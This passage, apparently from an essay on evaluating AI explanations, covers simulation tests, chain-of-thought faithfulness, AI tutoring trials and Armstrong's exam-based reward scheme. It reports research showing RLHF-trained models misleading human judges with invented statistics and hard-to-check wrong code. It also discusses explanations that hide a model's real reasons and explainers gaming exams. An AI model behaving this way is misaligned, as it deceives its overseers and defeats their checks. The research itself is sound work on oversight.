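| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
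| Correct judgments when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

One kind of explanation was better at helping people catch the AI's mistakes, but the prediction task didn't show this. The people judging the food preferred the less helpful kind. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that having to predict what an AI will do forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them and accept the recommendation.

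The prediction task was a weak simulation test because the explanations stayed in view and people knew the true fat content. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that it would be right would have beaten the average score of 64%. But the warning also applies to better tests, because a simulation test only shows what people can do with an explanation when they have to use it. If the officer's job is to catch bad refusals, the tester should also give him real decisions to make, including some that the program gets wrong.

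Asking people to talk through their answers may also change how they use explanations. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people judge the food while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. The group is tiny, but a tester who wants to see how officers normally work should wait until they have finished before asking about their reasons.

### Understanding a false account of the machine

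An officer can fully understand the program's explanation and still be wrong about the program. Suppose the program rejected the applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation mentioned only her short time in the job. The officer predicts that she would get the loan if she had three more years in the job. The tester runs the program with that change, and it rejects her again. The officer reasoned correctly from the explanation, but the explanation wasn't faithful, because it didn't report what had produced the decision.

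An explanation can be unfaithful even if everything in it is true. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't often eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect it to answer yes again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

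Chen and colleagues check for this with what they call counterfactual simulatability. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Another model then writes up to ten related questions. People read the explanation and say what it implies the first model will answer to each of them, or that it implies nothing. Finally, the researchers put the questions to the first model. The "precision" of the explanation is the share of people's predictions that come true:

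precision = predictions that match the model's answers / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, people will predict that it also answers that penguins can fly. The explanation is false about birds, but a correct prediction still counts in the explanation's favour, because the test measures how well people can predict the model's answers. Chen and colleagues also measure "generality", the variety of questions for which an explanation helps people make these predictions. An explanation about all birds applies to a wider range of questions than an explanation about eagles.

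People don't always agree about what an explanation implies. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some readers thought this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", but others objected that the explanation didn't mention the lifespan of either animal. Chen and colleagues told people to predict an answer only if the explanation, together with common sense, implied one.

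On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it answered first and explained afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way. Random guessing would give about 50%. The measure can detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made the models justify answers they hadn't given.

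Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01 to 0.02), although different people's ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4. Training a model to give explanations that people approve of may therefore make its explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

### Telling the two failures apart

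A wrong prediction in an ordinary simulation test can be the fault of the person making it or of the explanation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats such tests as evidence of both whether people can follow an explanation and whether it is faithful. To separate the two, a tester has to record what the explanation implies, what the person predicts and what the machine does.

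Suppose the program says that the applicant's short time in her job was the only reason it rejected her loan application. The tester asks what the program would decide if she had worked there three years longer. The explanation implies that the program would approve the loan.

| The officer predicts | The program decides | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approval | The officer followed the explanation, and it was right about the program. |
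| Refusal | Approval | The explanation was right, but the officer didn't follow it. |
| Approval | Refusal | The officer followed the explanation, but it was wrong about the program. |
| Refusal | Refusal | The explanation was wrong, and the officer either misread it or had reason to doubt it. |

In the last row, the officer would get credit for a correct prediction on an ordinary simulation test, even though the explanation failed and he may not have understood it. This can happen often when there are only two possible outputs.

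The remedies differ too. If most wrong predictions belong to the second row, the tester can reword the explanations or train the officers. If most belong to the third, training will lead to more wrong predictions, because the officers will follow false explanations more closely.

To fill in the table fairly, she should have a few independent readers agree on what each explanation implies before anyone runs the program. If the program is a language model, she should also run each input more than once, because the output can vary. If a model approves the same application seven times out of ten, nobody can predict its decisions perfectly, no matter how faithful its explanation is.

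### Whether language models report what drove their answers

High precision doesn't show that the explanation helped, since someone who knows only the model's first answer may guess that it will give the same one again. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without the explanation, and reports the improvement as a normalized gain, as Hake did with physics scores.

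Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave, and explained its answers. Five language models, some of them among the 18, then predicted how it would answer altered questions, which used real records that differed from the original in at most two details. Every model's explanations made these predictions more accurate, by between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. They also helped more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider can't work out from its answer.

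But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one question, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The four men died both times, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason. This looks like a hidden preference, which wasn't the usual pattern. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the altered record changed the person's education or occupation, but changes to sex, race or age made no difference.

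*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studied explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended requests, found less reason for optimism. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. Training the models to give better explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change their behaviour. The two studies are compatible, because a model that sorts patients by a dozen listed features may apply something like a rule that it can state, while an odd mistake may have no such rule behind it. Unfortunately, people are probably most likely to want an explanation when a model does something odd.

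### What people gain from these explanations

Both of those studies used language models as predictors, so they show that the explanations contain useful information but not that people can use it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, and then predicted again with the model's explanation in view.

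In Hong and Roth's study, the accuracy of people's predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be luck. People improved on five of seven kinds of follow-up question, stayed level on one and got slightly worse on another, although Hong and Roth say that explanations consistently improve predictions. People's sense of understanding rose far more than their accuracy, with average confidence going from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

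People did best when the follow-up question was about a reason given in the explanation. But they could be misled by a detail that only seemed relevant. One participant noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that it would call police officers' work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

Language models doing the same task gained much more from the explanations than people did, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since the models could decline to guess. But on the questions that both answered, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, when random guesses would match half the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they tested the narrower question of what an explanation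 implies. A tester who wants to know whether loan officers understand a program should therefore test loan officers rather than a model. Hong and Roth's study is small and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the study doesn't establish how much people learn from newer models' explanations.

### Planted hints

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. If adding the hint changes a model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

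In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tried to train models to write reasoning that shows what influenced their answers. On one set of exam questions, their hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answers 35% of the time. They rewarded the model for reasoning that let a second model predict what it would answer without the hint. After training, the second model's score for detecting when a hint had changed the answer, which also penalised false alarms, rose by about 35 points. But the first model had mostly learned to report one kind of influence. Predictions on altered questions without hints improved by only about 2 points, and the training didn't carry over to hints that argued against an option.

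Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary test questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning for each. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison used only one type of hint. Larger models aren't reliably more faithful. Mayne and colleagues found a clear improvement with size in one family of models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

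Asking a model for an explanation can also change what it does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that models can perform worse when they have to explain their output. If the bank's program normally gives reasons with its decisions, the tester should have it give reasons during the test too. Otherwise, she may be marking the officers against a program that behaves differently from the one they use.

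### Predicting outputs without understanding them

An officer could pass a simulation test without knowing why the program decides as it does. He may just have noticed that it refuses most people under 25. An engineer who knows exactly how the program adds up 40 weighted numbers might still fail the test because she can't do the sum in her head. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's internal weights would be perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone could predict anything from it.

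Predictions about ordinary new applications are the most open to this objection. Altered inputs are a better test because the tester can change one factor and keep everything else the same, as Woodward's account of explanation calls for. That is seldom possible with a house fire or a patient, but with a program it takes seconds. If the officer knows only that young applicants do badly, he can't say whether it's their age that counts against them or the short time most of them have spent in their jobs. So the tester can ask him about a 23-year-old with five years in the same job and a 40-year-old with six months. If the officer gets both right and can give the reason, he knows which fact made the difference, which is most of what an applicant wants to know when she asks why the bank refused her.

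Someone who can predict a program's decisions may still not know how it gets from the application to the decision. One program could calculate its decisions and another could look them up in an enormous table, like Block's imaginary machine. If they always made the same decisions, nobody could distinguish them by predicting what they would decide. An engineer who has to repair the program needs to know which kind it is, so a test of her understanding should include finding a fault inside it.

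The same limit applies to judging whether an explanation is faithful. Hong and Roth acknowledge that an explanation can help people predict a model's behavior even if the model made it up after answering. If predictions drawn from an explanation keep failing on a machine that behaves consistently, the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important. If they keep succeeding, the explanation is right about what affects the output, but it may still be wrong about the steps in between.

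A tester can learn more about what the officer understands by using the task that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed and asking him what would have to change for the program to approve the loan. He can't pass by tossing a coin, and his answer shows what he thinks mattered. She can then ask him for a change that would make no difference, and run the program with each change to check his answers. Hase and Bansal avoided open questions like these because they are hard to use with many people, but they are practical with one officer and one program.

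## When an AI system explains a subject to a person

When an AI system explains a subject such as algebra, chess or the effects of a new tax, the tester needs another source for the right answers, because the system may be wrong. By contrast, if a loan officer is trying to understand a program, the tester can check his predictions by running it. When the system explains a subject, the tester also has to remove the person's access to it before the test, since anyone who can still consult it may pass on its answers.

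### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in its play that human players lack. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

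"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. It called each pattern a concept and kept only those that passed two checks. First, training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept had to improve its performance on positions it hadn't seen, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. The grandmasters in the study therefore saw only concepts that a machine had already learned from examples.

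In one position, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero put it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the position of Black's king enough that, a few moves later, it was worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight.

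Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. The researchers then showed them the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would have played, but no explanation in words. Finally, the grandmasters solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
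| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Giving the grandmasters new puzzles is a much better test than asking whether they liked the moves, which they did. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to come before or after the lesson, so they couldn't have saved the easy ones for the end. But there were only 13 concepts. The grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (roughly, how far chance typically moves an average) of 0.12. Those counts of concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but much less certain than the reported standard error implies.

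The study had no comparison group either. The grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles had strange answers, and looked harder for strange moves the second time. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. They could have checked this possibility by showing AlphaZero's moves for one set of concepts to a grandmaster and testing him on another set.

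A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the system being explained also supplied the correct answers. In chess that is fairly safe, because AlphaZero's results against other players show that its moves are good. But it makes the scoring crude, because a grandmaster who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another scored the same as one who never thought of it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes grandmasters who did this.

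### Mathematics in a Turkish high school

The largest of these trials had a less favorable result. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and the students then worked on practice problems. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor. Both used GPT-4, but GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solutions, common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer. Afterwards, all the students took an exam without laptops or books. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to a practice problem.

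These are the average marks, adjusted for differences such as the students' earlier grades:

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Both tutors would have seemed a great success if the researchers had looked only at the practice marks. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored about 5 points lower than students who had never had an AI tutor, which is the 17% fall the paper reports. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor had no detectable effect on exam scores.

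GPT Base gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time, so it might have taught students mistakes. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* tested this by matching each exam problem to its practice problem. GPT Base's arithmetic errors may have hurt its users a little on the exam, but its logical errors made no statistically significant difference. The researchers think most of the harm came from students using GPT Base as a "crutch". The message students sent it most often was "What is the answer?"

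Students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better when they hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

The trial tested help with practice more than explanation, because a human teacher had already explained the topic to every student. GPT Base could have explained the problems to any student who asked. Students who had access to it did worse on average, but that doesn't show that its explanations were bad.

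### Other trials

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) got a much better result with 194 undergraduates in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In one week, half learned a topic at home from an AI tutor while the other half learned it in an active-learning class, and the next week they swapped. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and spent less time. Like GPT Tutor, the AI tutor had the worked solutions in its instructions, and it took students through them one step at a time.

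Help that a language model writes in advance can work too. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. The ChatGPT group gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for the group without hints. The difference between the two kinds of hint wasn't statistically significant. But it is easy to do better than no help, so the result is little evidence of whether the hints work better than a textbook.

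Web search is a harder comparison. In experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025), people looked up a topic with either a language model or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it. Those who used the language model wrote sparser and less original advice. Writing advice is a reasonable test of what people took in, although someone may write a short answer from lack of effort.

*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier comparison in which people who used ChatGPT for research found it easier than people who used a search engine, but seemed to explore the subject in less depth. It also describes undergraduates who said they were more engaged when they used ChatGPT, but then did worse on a test than a group that studied in the traditional way. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* suggests a reason. Searching forces people to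 compare pages and decide which to believe, and a ready-made answer lets them skip this.

### Why the results differ

Reviews that pool many trials report more favourable results than the Turkish trial. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large reviews from 2025 found moderate to large benefits for achievement and knowledge, with important caveats. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* reviews randomised trials, including 12 with 955 participants that tested language models as personal learning aids. Participants who used the models scored higher on knowledge tests by about half the typical spread in scores.

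The effect varies widely around that average. The reviewers calculate that the effect in a new trial of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.81 to a rise of 1.88 on that scale. A teacher who read only the average would expect a clear benefit, but her class might be worse off. The reviewers also rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

The obvious explanations for the variation have little support. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another review, found no statistically significant differences by discipline, type of test, course length, type of task, AI product or model version. GPT-4 is better at reasoning than its predecessor, but students didn't reliably learn more with it. The reviewers suggest that the tasks seldom required better reasoning.

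That list leaves out whether the system gave students the answer, which was the difference between the two tutors in Turkey. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) draws on wider evidence and similarly concludes that general-purpose chatbots without built-in support for learning can harm critical thinking, because students can use them to skip the struggle needed to acquire a skill.

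This is probably the most important difference, but the trials don't isolate it. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the right answers and in holding them back. The Harvard trial compared its tutor with a class, while the GPT Tutor trial compared its tutor with an extra practice session using books, so the two results can't show which tutor was better. To settle the matter, a trial would give two groups the same correct explanations, let only one group see the final answers, and test both without the system.

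### An explainer rewarded for approval

Suppose the office paid Arlene a bonus each time Bob said "I see". She could earn it by explaining the photocopier well, or by sounding confident, leaving out the awkward cases and stopping before he thought of a question. If she cares only about the bonus, she will use whichever method gets him to say it more often, whether or not he understands.

Developers have trained many language models on something like this bonus. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

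In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

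| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments like those that had convinced earlier judges | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Outputs like those that users of a public chatbot site preferred | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that passed the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

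The models barely became more correct. After the first kind of training, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They weren't being lazy, since on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training than before it.

The trained model's arguments had become more consistent, and its invented evidence more believable. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model's programs had become harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

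As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models by directly rewarding correct answers. These models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from what the original training rewarded.

The models were small even for 2024, and the judges were short of time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The judges decided only whether an answer was right, and nobody tested whether a person who accepted a right answer understood why it was right. But if training on approval can lead people to accept false answers they are paid to catch, it can surely lead people who aren't looking for mistakes to say "I see" when they haven't understood.

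Rewarding something closer to understanding helps only if the measure of it is good. For example, when researchers trained the two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour better, the new explanations misled the stronger predictors.

### Armstrong's exam

In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, proposed instead rewarding the AI when the person it has been talking to passes an exam.

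He worries that an AI can tell the truth without helping its listener understand. It might say that a plan will reduce the number of people with cancer without mentioning that this is because everyone will be dead. Or it might give an accurate answer in terms that even an expert can't follow. An exam is meant to detect both problems, because someone who has learned nothing useful from a true statement can't use it to answer new questions.

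Suppose an AI advises a mayor on whether to charge drivers for entering the city centre. Armstrong's scheme would go roughly like this:

1. Two AIs start with the same information about the city. From this, someone draws up an enormous set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the number 12 bus will run faster next year. On the starting information, "yes" and "no" are about equally likely for each. For every question, the set also contains its opposite.
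2. The first AI receives new evidence, such as the results of a pilot scheme, and explains to the mayor what it now expects.
3. Chance picks one question from the set. The second AI, which has seen neither the new evidence nor the conversation, puts the question into words that she can understand.
4. The mayor answers. If she is right, both AIs get the reward.

The test includes opposites because the first AI could otherwise tell her to say "no" to everything. The second AI must not know the answer, because its goal is also for her to pass and it would tell her. It can't chat with her either, because she might repeat what she had heard and it might work out the answer from that.

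One question is enough because the first AI can't predict which it will be. If the set has a million questions and the mayor has memorised the answers to 1,000, she will get a random question right 50.05% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. If she can work out the answers to 60% of them and guesses the rest, she will be right 80% of the time. Over thousands of conversations, the AI gets more reward by giving people a way to work out the answers. But a single answer shows almost nothing about this particular mayor, so a tester would need a sample of questions like the one Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend to judge her.

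Armstrong would hold the exam only occasionally and without warning, so that most people could listen and get on with their work. How well this works depends on what else earns the AI a reward. Suppose it also gets 1 point whenever a user is satisfied, and a flattering explanation raises the chance of satisfaction by 20 percentage points but lowers the chance of a correct exam answer by 10. If exams follow 1% of conversations, flattery gains the AI an average of 0.2 points per conversation and loses it 0.001 times the exam reward. The exam reward must therefore exceed 200 points for an honest explanation to earn more than a flattering one.

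### Teaching to the test

A commenter on Armstrong's proposal objected that the first AI could compress the answers into a code and teach it to the mayor, who could learn it without understanding the subject. The reply was that the code would have to run on a human mind, and understanding helps people run such codes. This reply is fair up to a point, because a person can't remember a million answers unless they are connected.

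But they can be consistent in a shallow way. Suppose the pilot scheme was good for buses, and the AI tells the mayor to choose whichever answer is better for buses. If that is right for 70% of the questions, she will score 70% without knowing why a charge helps buses or when it would stop helping. Including the opposite of each question doesn't prevent this, because her answer changes with the question. The officer who noticed that the bank's program refuses most people under 25 had the same kind of rule.

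The remedy is to give extra weight to questions where the rule and the explanation lead to different answers. If the charge helps buses by reducing traffic, it will do little for a bus that already has its own lane, and a mayor who is following the rule will get a question about that bus wrong. This method works only if someone anticipates the rule.

Keeping questions secret doesn't prevent teaching to the test if the questions are predictable. In the programming experiment, the model had no access to the judges' tests. But it had trained on the two easiest tests for each problem, and the judges also wrote mostly simple tests, so programs that passed the training tests tended to pass the judges' tests too. The full test set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, caught the errors. An examiner should draw questions from the whole scope, including the tedious and difficult parts she would normally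 skip.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

An exam about cancer rates won't reveal that everybody will be dead unless it includes a question about that. Armstrong's scheme picks questions at random from a set, and each question must be formally defined in advance. In the disaster he describes, nobody has defined the question that would reveal it, so the exam can't include that question.

Another commenter made the related point that a set of questions covering everything the AI has information about will mostly concern things the mayor doesn't care about. She could do well on average but still miss the one change that matters, such as that the charge will close the hospital's car park. This problem was conceded in the reply.

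One commenter on the post suggested having a third AI write the questions. It would earn a reward when the second AI considers both answers equally likely, the first AI can answer correctly, and the mayor gets it wrong. This would encourage the third AI to ask about what the mayor had failed to understand, but also to ask unfair questions about facts that the first AI never mentioned. The commenter noted that the questions should be hard but not impossible.

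People can do part of this job. Before the exam, the mayor's bus manager, a shopkeeper and a hospital nurse could each write down what they would want to know about the charge. None of them needs to understand the AI's model of the city. The first AI shouldn't see their lists until it has finished explaining.

### An examiner who knows less than the explainer

Arlene could mark Bob's answers because she knew the photocopier. The AI may know the effects of the charge better than anyone in the mayor's office. Someone there can still ask the questions, but will have trouble marking the answers.

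If the examiner marks the mayor's answers against what the AI expects, she passes by agreeing with the AI. She may have understood its explanation, but the mark doesn't show whether the explanation is true. The pupil who gave perfect answers about the seasons from a false theory was in the same position. The problem is worse with an AI because it may detect that answers are marked against its own opinion, and it can then earn its reward by teaching people its mistakes.

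A second expert who has no stake in the result would be better, and so would a different AI system if it doesn't share the first one's errors, though two models trained on similar text may well do so. Wen and colleagues mention other kinds of help for people who judge AI output, such as a model that criticises the answer or two models that debate it. They add that most work on these methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind an examiner can't spot unaided.

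An examiner can also check a person's predictions against what happens, for example by having the mayor predict next year's bus times and then measuring them. She might make 20 predictions on matters where the starting information didn't favor either outcome. If she were only guessing, she would get at least 15 right about 2% of the time. That figure assumes that the 20 outcomes are unrelated, and bus times in one city aren't, so the predictions should cover different things. She should also write down her reasons, because a prediction can come true for a different reason, such as buses running faster only because the city bought new ones.

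The mayor may have to decide before the results come in. She can ask for some predictions about next month, or about cities that already charge drivers and whose results she hasn't seen. Predictions about chess and programming are easier to check, since someone can play out the position or run the program the same afternoon. No measurement can settle questions of value, such as whether the charge is fair, but an exam can still show whether she knows who would pay it.

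### Language models as examiners

A language model can keep asking questions indefinitely, and it can mark a thousand written answers in a morning. The usual way to check its marks is to compare them with a teacher's. When 38 trainee science teachers had ChatGPT mark their own answers in a unit on chemical quantities, its marks had a correlation of 0.88 with their instructor's marks and 0.67 with the final scores.

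A correlation of 0.88 is high, but it shows only that the model and the instructor ranked people similarly. A model that gave everybody 10 points more than the instructor did would correlate perfectly with her and still pass some people who should fail. So a tester should also compare their verdicts. Suppose the instructor passes 60 answers out of 100, and the model agrees with her on 90. If the model passed all ten disputed answers, it passed a quarter of the 40 she failed, which would be far too many if the subject were a hospital pump.

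The comparison also has to be with people who know the subject. In the programming experiment, the judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the automatic reward and 0.63 with one another, so by the usual standard the reward was nearly as good as another person. But they matched partly because both were too favorable to easy tests, and after a model had trained on the reward, programs that didn't work passed both the reward and the judges.

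This matters most when the examiner's marks are used to train the explainer. An examiner that agrees with human graders on ordinary answers may not agree with them on answers that an AI has coached people to give. A model that marks the mayor's answers might reward phrases it associates with understanding, and the first AI would soon learn to teach her those phrases. The tester should have a person who knows the subject re-mark random samples of the answers throughout training, because a check at the start covers only answers given before the coaching began.

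Using models to write questions seems safer, since a person can check each question before it's used. A model can write 50 new copying jobs for Bob in a minute, and Arlene can cross out any that her explanation didn't prepare him to do. Marking the rest is easy, because Bob can try them on the photocopier.
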